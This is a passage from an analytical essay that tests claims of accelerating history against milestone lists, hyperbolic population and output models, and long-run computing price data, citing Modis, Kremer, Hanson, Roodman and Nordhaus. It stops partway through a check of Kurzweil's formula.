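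The lists he started from had similar problems. Modis himself complains that Sagan seems to have named events to match the divisions of his calendar rather than the events' actual spacing. Three of the lists, including Sagan's and the *Britannica*'s, have an entry dated to the present. The gap before such an entry always equals the age of the previous event, so the point lands near the line whatever that event is.

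Kurzweil's own list has another bias. It includes mammals, primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and the subspecies *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group is a subset of the one before, so each has to be younger. A botanist's list narrowing down to the English oak would also have dates that cluster near the present.

History may still have accelerated. It is hard to believe that an average century of the Stone Age brought as much change as the twentieth. But the straight line would appear either way, so it isn't evidence of acceleration. Better evidence would come from something people can count the same way at every date.

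### Does the curve always end now?

In a related objection, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chart like Kurzweil's will show a singularity at whatever moment someone draws it. Kurzweil's line stops about 30 years before the present, and the blogger Kevin Drum extended it. If the gap between an event and its successor is always half the event's age, an event ten years ago had a successor within five years, and an event last week had one within a few days. Major transitions should therefore already be arriving all the time. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

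Kelly is right that the axis counts years back from the present, so a straight line of slope one can only end at the present. He is also right that an exponential has no special point, and that its steep part seems to be wherever the graph stops. A hyperbola, however, has a fixed end date. If that date is 2029, a chart drawn in 1800 should not be straight. The industrial revolution, which Modis dates to 1775, would be 25 years old on that chart, and a straight line would put the next transition within about 13 years, but the actual gap was 125 years.

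We can test this by leaving the end date free in the fit. Dropping every milestone after the industrial revolution leaves 23 gaps, all complete by 1775. The best-fitting end date for these gaps is around 2130, and 2029 fits almost as well. Forcing the curve to end in 1800 raises the squared error by about 40%, which puts that date outside the 95% range. The literal version of Kelly's claim is therefore wrong for Modis's list.

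However, the test is weaker evidence against Kelly than it looks, because Modis chose the milestones looking back from 2000. A list built in equal steps back from 2000 would still point to 2000 without its last few entries. Franklin would have made a different list, probably with more eighteenth-century milestones, and his curve might well have ended near 1800.

According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams actually made two such calculations a century later, in 1909. One put the end in 1921, only 12 years away, as Kelly would predict. The other gave 2025, which is close to the modern estimates. More recent authors have also tended to find end dates near their own time. Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 in a 2001 paper, and Panov, applying a different method from Korotayev's to his own list, got 2004 in work he presented in 2003.

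### How independent are the lists?

Defenders reply that separate authors keep finding the same curve. Korotayev had strong doubts about the accuracy, selection and dating of the milestones. He says he began to take the milestones seriously only when Modis's list and Panov's gave nearly identical equations.

The fifteen lists on Kurzweil's pooled chart give this reply little support. Two of them are Modis's own. He says the other twelve lists in his 2002 collection influenced his thirteenth to some extent, so pooling it with them partly counts the same choices twice. Modis also supplied the exact dates for Sagan's, the museum's and Boyer's lists.

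The lists have the least data on recent history, the period that matters most to the question of a coming singularity. Several stop at the appearance of modern humans, and the museum's list ends with Columbus. Modis found that only one of the twelve outside lists, Sagan's, dealt with the twentieth century, and he distrusted its dates for that period. He added his own list partly to fill this gap, so the milestones of the last hundred years are largely his choice.

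Panov's list is much better evidence, because he and Modis worked without knowing about each other, Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva. Korotayev compared their bibliographies and found no source in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were Russian works and nine were Western works in Russian translation, while all of Modis's were in English. Their lists also differ considerably. Only the origin of life has about the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match.

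Korotayev takes the agreement between such different lists as a sign of a real law, but the mismatch in events supports the sceptics at least as well. If the curve came from a fixed set of great transitions, two careful authors should have found many of the same ones, whereas a habit of taking proportional steps back from the present could produce the same line from entirely different events. Panov and Modis used independent sources, but both counted back from about the year 2000, with steps averaging a factor of 2.67 for Panov and 2.3 for Modis.

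### Forecasts and what followed

Forecasts are a fairer test than fits to past events, because the forecaster cannot choose among events that have not happened yet. Modis made his forecasts by converting the gaps between milestones into "complexity". He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. For example, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

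He fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In the exponential curve, each gap is 2.13 times shorter than the one before. In calendar time this is again a hyperbola, because infinitely many shrinking gaps add up to a finite period. The other curve assumes that total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount added per milestone rises to a peak and then falls. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise treats the milestones as consistent with either the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

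| | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First gap after 1995 | 13.4 years | 38 years |
| Second gap | 6.3 years | 45 years |
| Third gap | 3.0 years | 69 years |
| Implied milestones | 2008, 2015, 2018 | 2033, 2078, 2147 |
| All later milestones | By 2020 | Further and further apart |

The 2002 paper gives the logistic dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152 because it counts from 2000 instead of the 1995 milestone. Modis preferred the logistic fit, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. He also thought it absurd that people who were then middle-aged would live to see all the change that could ever happen.

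The statistical case was fragile. The last observed gap, which began in 1950, lasted 45 years in Modis's data. The logistic formula gives 42 years and the exponential 29, so this gap favours the logistic curve. But its length depends on Modis's decision to place no milestone between the transistor and the internet, where Kurzweil's list has the personal computer. Modis also had no spread of opinion from which to estimate the error on his twentieth-century milestones, so he assigned them the average error of the rest.

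Twenty years later, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that the three milestones predicted by the exponential had not appeared. He took this as confirmation that there was no need for a Singularity. He expected the milestone of about 2033 to be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2022) repeated the forecast of milestones in 2033 and 2078.

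It is reasonable to say that there were not three developments as important as the internet between 2008 and 2018. Someone who disagreed could propose the iPhone in 2007, CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. These are close to the predicted dates. Modis would presumably answer that they are too small, but he has no measure of size apart from the gaps themselves, and he decides which events count toward his own forecast.

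Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, counted AI as a milestone that had already happened. His newest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), dates it to 2023, 15 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic one. The gap since the internet is therefore 28 years, shorter than both the previous gap of 45 years and the 38-year minimum in his 2002 logistic curve. By his own count, the gaps were still shrinking after the date when he had said they would begin to grow.

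The older entries have changed too. The 2002 list dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000. The 2026 list puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. Changes of this size barely show on a chart that covers billions of years, which is one reason the line looks much the same after so many revisions. Modis acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective, and says he offset this by checking his choices against the views of Nobel laureates and other reputable sources.

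Modis has also changed his view of how much complexity AI will add. In 2023 he expected it to add somewhat less than the internet. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) called the two comparable, and in 2026 he forecast that AI would add more. Under his definition, a milestone's complexity depends on how long the next one takes to arrive, so nobody can know yet how much AI will add. He now expects the next milestone around 2050.

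The supposed peak of change has moved as well. In 2002 Modis calculated that complexity had grown fastest around 1990. The 2026 fit puts the peak at roughly 2015, about 70% of the way from the internet milestone to the AI one. The estimated peak moved about 25 years later in the 24 years between the two calculations, so Kelly's complaint about Kurzweil's singularity applies to Modis's turning point too.

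## Does the history of population and output show acceleration?

Counting people or goods avoids having to choose milestones, since a person in 5000 BCE is the same unit as a person today. Population growth has clearly sped up. The population doubled about every 1,800 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and more than doubled in the 40 years after 1950. The dispute is over whether population and output followed a single accelerating curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date, or jumped from one fairly constant growth rate to another.

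### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans, because people can communicate and work together against nature. They fitted this assumption to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

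N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a simple hyperbola. The exact day was a joke. The end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out.

The table compares the formula with later estimates. The figures up to 1990 are the ones the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He took most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

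| Year | Formula | Estimated or actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 16 million | 4 million |
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

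For more than three decades, the formula underestimated world population. A 1987 letter to *Science* listed by Umpleby was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the formula in 1994. But by 2000 the formula was 15% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three and a half times too high. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

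The formula is also wrong in the early rows, giving four times the right number of people in 10,000 BCE and little more than half the right number in the year 1. It was published with a typical error of 7%, but the data behind it included nothing from before the year 1.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer explained the hyperbola economically. Discovering an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Better technology then feeds more people. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level.

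Let p be population, A the level of technology, g research productivity per person and α a number below 1 that measures how output responds to extra labour on a fixed amount of land. The hyperbola follows in three steps:

1. Output is Ap^α, so income per person is Ap^(α−1). If income stays at subsistence, p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
2. Technology grows at the rate gp.
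3. Population therefore grows at the rate cp, where c = g/(1−α). This means dp/dt = cp², and the solution is p = 1/(c(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at t*.

When 1−α is one third, doubling technology allows eight times as many people to be supported. Research effort in this model is the population itself, so it grows with technology, unlike the spending in Kurzweil's equations.

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian step. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not to noticeably higher incomes.

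To test the whole model, Kremer checked whether the population growth rate rose in proportion to population over the last million years, and found that it roughly did. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If this relationship is extrapolated from the 1990 population of 5.33 billion, population becomes infinite after 36 years, which again gives 2026.

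Recent centuries, when growth rates were largest, account for much of the high percentage. Calculating how long each stretch of growth should have taken is more revealing. On the hyperbola, growth from p₁ to p₂ takes (1/c)(1/p₁ − 1/p₂) years, where 1/c is about 191 billion person-years by Kremer's estimate.

| Growth in population | Period | Years on the hyperbola | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|
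| 125,000 to 4 million | 1,000,000 to 10,000 BCE | 1.5 million | 990,000 |
| 4 million to 170 million | 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 47,000 | 10,000 |
| 170 million to 545 million | 1 to 1600 | 770 | 1,600 |
| 545 million to 5.3 billion | 1650 to 1990 | 314 | 340 |

The hyperbola fits well after 1650. But population grew almost five times as fast as the hyperbola predicts while farming spread, and then only half as fast as it predicts for sixteen centuries. Kremer attributes some of the shortfall to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. He also notes that when he gives long periods more weight, population helps predict growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE.

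His model also offers an explanation for the recent slowdown. Population can't grow arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. Richer people have fewer children, so population growth falls. In this account, rising incomes can end hyperbolic growth without famine or exhausted resources.

Kremer also considered whether technological progress might have accelerated on its own, without population growth, which is closer to Kurzweil's claim. To match the population data, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate showed no such increase.

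### Regions cut off by the sea

World population and technology rose together, so it is hard to tell from world totals which caused which. Kremer therefore compared regions that had been isolated from each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster.

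By 1500 the ranking matched the prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars. Australia's foragers came third, and the Tasmanians, who lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, came fourth. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited, or 1 in 120 counting Flinders Island.

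| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

This is the most persuasive part of Kremer's case because the outcome did not depend on his choice of curve, but it rests on only five cases. Large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The model fits the magnitudes less well than the ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and it needs a value of c more than six times the one from the world data to match the Old World. Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, which cannot happen in a model where technology only improves.

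### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output may be a better measure than population now that people no longer turn most of their gains into larger families. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000), the economist Robin Hanson uses DeLong's (1998) series of world output, replaces its oldest population figures, and rejects the single accelerating curve. In his account, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate for a long time, until a new way of producing things takes over and grows at a much faster constant rate.

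He combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A high value of a makes the transition abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. His best fit has an abrupt change from foraging to farming (a = 2.4) and a slow one from farming to industry (a = 0.094).

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 150-fold |
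| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The "mode" before foraging is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. If a fourth economic mode sped up growth as much as one of the previous three did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

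Hanson's dates for this change vary more than his growth rates. If each economic mode lasts until output has grown about as much as it did under an earlier mode, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the growth gives 2067 or 2075. He originally concluded that the world "will likely see" such a change within a century, but in the later version quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote only that it "could".

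Even the growth rates depend on which of two models is used, and both fit about equally well. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode version. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time from under three weeks to four years.

Hanson's preferred model has a worse forecasting record than the sum of exponentials. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, while the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold and the actual figure was 37-fold. Since then, it has overestimated growth. Its parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled in the data Roodman uses. The model's 6.3-year doubling time for the world economy has not yet been observed.

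Hanson later described the current doubling time as about 15 years. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts the speed-up from foraging to farming at about 250-fold. Econlib (2008) quotes his conclusion that a new speed-up of 60- to 250-fold would have the economy doubling in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The old figure of 6.3 years gives a range much closer to his.

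### Roodman's random paths

In an analysis for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Roodman added random shocks to the model to represent events that a smooth curve leaves out, such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In his equation, the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output, and the shocks raise or lower that rate. A shock has lasting effects because it changes the level from which later growth starts.

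His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. He fitted the model and simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories.

Starting from the 2019 level, output in the model's median path becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. These figures account for random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. A smooth version of the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Output would have to grow about 11% a year from 2019 to get there, compared with an average of 3.7% over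 the previous 19 years.

Roodman's own test suggests that the equation misses something. He refitted the model to the data before each date and compared the next observation with the model's simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of those paths, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random through the series. Roodman's technical paper (2020) puts the probability of a surprise as large as the nineteenth-century surge at about 0.1, so the evidence is not conclusive.

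The model treats the slowdown since the 1960s as random variation. It has no term for falling birth rates, so in the model slower growth can delay the explosion, but the explosion remains practically certain. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he grants that this one may be different.

Roodman also shows that other growth models can produce the same explosion. Textbook models have several inputs, such as labour, capital, skills and technology, and usually assume that labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model. If people instead reinvest output in all the inputs, growth can accelerate. When every input doubles, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and people use each of them twice as well. With four times as much to reinvest, the inputs then triple in the next generation, and output rises ninefold. Growth keeps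 accelerating until something interrupts this feedback. In one of his simulations, the economy exhausts its natural resources and output collapses. He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a forecast for 2047.

### One curve or a few jumps?

Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* questions whether the early data can support any of this. Many of the figures are guesses. McEvedy and Jones, whose numbers underlie much of this work, wrote in a passage that Roodman quotes, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The people who made the guesses often had a theory of how population grew, so a curve fitted to their figures may partly recover that theory.

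The apparent acceleration during the farming era depends heavily on the estimate of population in the year 1. With the usual figure of 170 million, population grew 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.061% a year over the next 1,500. If the true figure was 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, a slight slowdown. An error of that size is plausible. Bradshaw (2026) notes that there were no accurate censuses for most of human existence and that global counts began in earnest only in the 1950s.

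Output data do not provide an independent check. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), DeLong built his series from Kremer's population figures and Angus Maddison's income estimates, and Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Since almost everyone then lived near subsistence, early output is roughly population multiplied by a constant.

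Archaeology provides some independent but messy evidence. Radiocarbon dates suggest that forager populations in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, roughly as fast as farming populations elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's model, whose foraging mode grows more than a hundred times more slowly. Garfinkel's preferred alternative to the hyperbola is that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

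Roodman replied in the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He agreed that the data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may be no better than a verbal argument. But he objected to judging curves without a model of the errors, because any curve fits if the errors are allowed to be large enough. He also thought Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis too narrowly by testing whether growth rates were proportional to output. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is output. Garfinkel's version is the case B = 1, but any B above zero makes growth accelerate and eventually become infinite, so evidence against exact proportionality is not evidence against acceleration.

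Kremer answered this kind of criticism by appealing to simplicity. He argued that one equation with an economic rationale covers a million years, while an account based on separate jumps needs a new explanation for each one. This argument would be stronger if the equation fitted the start of farming and the centuries after it better.

Recent work suggests that no single curve fits the history of population growth. Yakovenko refitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have become infinite in 3130. Around 1700, population switched to a much steeper hyperbola that would become infinite in 2030. If it had stayed on the earlier path, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

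This contradicts von Foerster and his colleagues' 1960 calculation that Elizabeth I could have predicted their doomsday to within 110 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. Yakovenko's fit to data up to 1700 gives an end date eleven centuries too late. His estimates for the early period come from a historical database with the same weaknesses as the others, but the break around 1700 is so large that even considerable errors would not eliminate it. Roodman's unexpectedly high values for the nineteenth century also suggest a break with the past.

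Yakovenko's forecast is less convincing than his account of the past. He expects population to peak at 8.2 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. His formula produces this fall because it is nearly symmetrical around 2030, so the three decades after the peak mirror the three before it. Population had already reached 8.06 billion in 2023, and the United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

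End dates differ widely between studies, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that they shift with the period fitted.

| Study | Data | Date of infinite growth |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's rejected hyperbola | Output, 2 million BCE to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
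| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2023 | 2030 |

Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used both population and output to estimate that the singularity would occur in 2052, give or take ten years. When they fixed the end date of the population curve at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and let the exponent vary, the exponent changed only from 0.88 to 1.14, so a good fit does little to determine the date, as with Modis's milestones.

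Whether growth followed one curve or several jumps affects how to interpret the recent slowdown. In Kremer's model, growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer led to more people, and therefore more inventors. AI Impacts points out that this limit is biological and might not apply if machines could substitute for human labour. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another growth explosion. If growth came in jumps, AI has no underlying acceleration to restore, and the case for a new jump rests on an analogy with the arrival of farming and industry.

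## Has the price of computing fallen at an accelerating rate?

The falling price of calculation is Kurzweil's best evidence for accelerating returns, because it covers a century and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines ranged from the tabulators of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upward, and he concluded that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

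Kurzweil adds that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. Any exponential eventually grows this fast, even with a constant doubling time, so the claim of acceleration depends on whether doubling times shrank.

### Gray's three periods and Nordhaus's break

The computer scientist Jim Gray had already described a similar pattern in his lecture for the 1998 Turing Award. In *What Next?*, Gray (1999) multiplied a machine's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the system's price spread over three years. By this measure, performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

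The economist William Nordhaus assembled a much larger collection of 253 devices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He compared them with a clerk working by hand and found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after the Second World War. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

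The table converts Nordhaus's rates into doubling times and sets them beside Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula | Doubling time, Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 3.1 years | No clear improvement |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
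| 1995–2006 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |

In Nordhaus's data, progress jumped in the 1940s, slowed for three decades and jumped again in the mid-1980s. He could not explain the slowdown. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed a different dataset in 2008 and also found that growth in instructions per second per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then picked up. This pattern is more like Hanson's account of economic history, in which growth jumps between fairly steady rates, than like Kurzweil's smooth curve.

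In Nordhaus's data, the trend changed more sharply during the Second World War than at almost any other time. This conflicts with a popular reading of Kurzweil's chart. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has kept the chart up to date, argues that the pace of innovation does not depend on the economy. In *Transcending Moore's Law*, Jurvetson (2009) says that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend.

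### How much did computing improve before 1945?

Kurzweil's formula implies that speed per dollar rose by a factor of about three million between 1900 and 1960. Nordhaus's rates imply a factor of about 1,000, and Gray's imply a factor between 400 and 1,000, depending on how one treats the overlap between his first two periods.

Most of this disagreement is about the years before electronic computers. AI Impacts describes growth before the 1940s as small and ambiguous. In a series that Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber compiled in 2014, speed per dollar in that period grew tenfold about every twenty years, or doubled about every six. Nordhaus had little reliable data for these years. He and a colleague collected information on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he trusted both the price and the performance figures for only 12. Estimates for the same machine could vary by a factor of three.

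Kurzweil's formula also starts from a surprisingly low level, and if that level is too low, the growth that follows will look too steep. The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours. Nordhaus reports that Herman Hollerith's tabulator processed 0.53 census cards a second in a government test in 1889. If one card counts as one calculation, the formula implies that a machine this fast would have cost $53 million in 1900. A calculation in Kurzweil's sense is probably worth many cards, but even if it were worth a hundred, the implied price would be about $500,000 for a machine that could only count.

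Another possible reason for the gap is that Nordhaus includes labour and other operating costs, while Kurzweil counts only what $1,000 worth of machine can do. An adding machine needs a clerk, and a faster machine does not lower the clerk's wages.

In all of these series, the price of computing fell much faster after the war than before it. In that broad sense, the decline accelerated over the twentieth century.

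### Comparing an adding machine with a laptop

No single test works for every machine in a series this long, so researchers have to combine several. Nordhaus's unit of computing power is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. For machines built before the Second World War, he mostly used addition speed. For those from the 1940s to the 1970s, he used a formula that also includes memory, the length of the numbers and the time needed to get data in and out. Modern computers get a score from SPEC, a set of timed programs that includes file compression, chess and weather modelling.

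Errors could accumulate at each join, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain. A colleague had an ordinary Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took about six minutes in total. By this direct measure, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The chained series gave a similar figure, 410 billion. The check covers only arithmetic, though. Nordhaus thinks his series understates progress, because a century ago no amount of money could have bought most of what a modern computer does.

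The choice of test matters more over short periods. Nordhaus compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one test and 38% on the other. Between 1992 and 2002, one popular test showed about a 180-fold improvement, and his own measure about 490-fold.

Measures of price differ even more. Between 1990 and 2004, the US government's price index for personal computers fell 29% a year relative to other prices, halving about every 2.4 years. Nordhaus's price of computing power fell 57% a year between 1990 and 2002, halving every 1.2 years. (Both rates are continuously compounded.) Government statisticians estimate how much each feature adds to a computer's price, and many features have little to do with calculation. In late 2005, for example, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that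 contained it cost $809. The rest paid for things like the disk drive, the case and the software, whose prices had not fallen nearly as fast.

Both figures are correct. The government's index better measures what people get from a new computer, while Nordhaus's better measures the cost of a calculation, which is what AI forecasters want to know. The inflation adjustment matters less. Measuring the cost of computing in hours of work instead of dollars makes Nordhaus's improvement since 1850 ten times larger, but adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the annual rate of improvement.

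A series can also switch from one kind of machine to another. Jurvetson notes that the seven newest points in his update are all Nvidia chips, whereas CPUs had dominated the previous thirty years. GPUs offer more arithmetic per dollar, but only for parallel work. A CPU-only chart would have flattened sooner, and it is probably the more relevant one for someone who wants to run ordinary office software.

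Finally, the long series share data. The roboticist Moravec published data on early machines that many later authors reused. Gray lists him as a source. AI Impacts reports that much of Nordhaus's original 2001 data also came from Moravec, as did most of the database that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended. Several charts with the same shape may therefore amount to only one or two independent observations.

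### A hyperbola, a double exponential or two straight lines?

The most careful statistical test of the acceleration comes from the Santa Fe Institute, in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It uses six measures from a database by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee: storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only machines that beat everything before them, so they would not need data on every machine ever sold.

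They fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time and the Greek letters are constants. When λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point performance is infinite. If λ were −0.05, for example, the doubling time would get one year shorter about every 29 years.

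The best-fitting value of λ was negative for all six measures, and its difference from zero was statistically significant, so an exponential with a constant rate does not fit the long-run data. The estimated dates at which performance would become infinite were so uncertain that Nagy and colleagues considered them useless for predicting timing.

They then compared this hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of ordinary exponentials joined by a single change of rate. They scored each curve on how well it fit, with a penalty for extra constants. The pair of exponentials beat the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential on four, but all the differences were too small to establish which curve was best.

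This makes it hard to infer a law of acceleration from the data. If progress was slow before the war and fast afterwards, any curve that bends upward will fit better than a straight line, even if the growth rate changed only once. Nagy and colleagues dislike the two-exponential version because a model that allows one unexplained change of rate cannot predict the next. They are right, but this is a reason to distrust long-range forecasts rather than to prefer a smooth curve.

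### Tuomi's objection

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi takes Mollick's point about the law's changing meaning further. He objects that people have applied the law to the economics of computing and even the development of society, often well beyond the assumptions that made it valid. If Tuomi is right, evidence for one version of the law is not automatically evidence for another.

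Kurzweil's main answer, already in his 2001 essay, is that speed per dollar was rising before anyone had made a chip, so his case does not depend on transistors.

This is a good defence against the charge that he relies on Moore's Law. But his own measure has a similar problem, because the meaning of "a calculation" has also changed. In 1900 it meant adding to a running total, in 1980 it meant carrying out one instruction, and on a recent AI chip it can mean multiplying two four-bit numbers. Nordhaus's check suggests that a careful researcher can account for the earlier changes. The most recent change makes a large difference to whether Kurzweil's forecast came true.

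### Kurzweil's formula against recent chips

Kurzweil's formula is log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is 4.505, so the right-hand side is 27.03 − 11, or about 16. The formula therefore predicts that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, 5 × 10^16 in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^17 in 2026.

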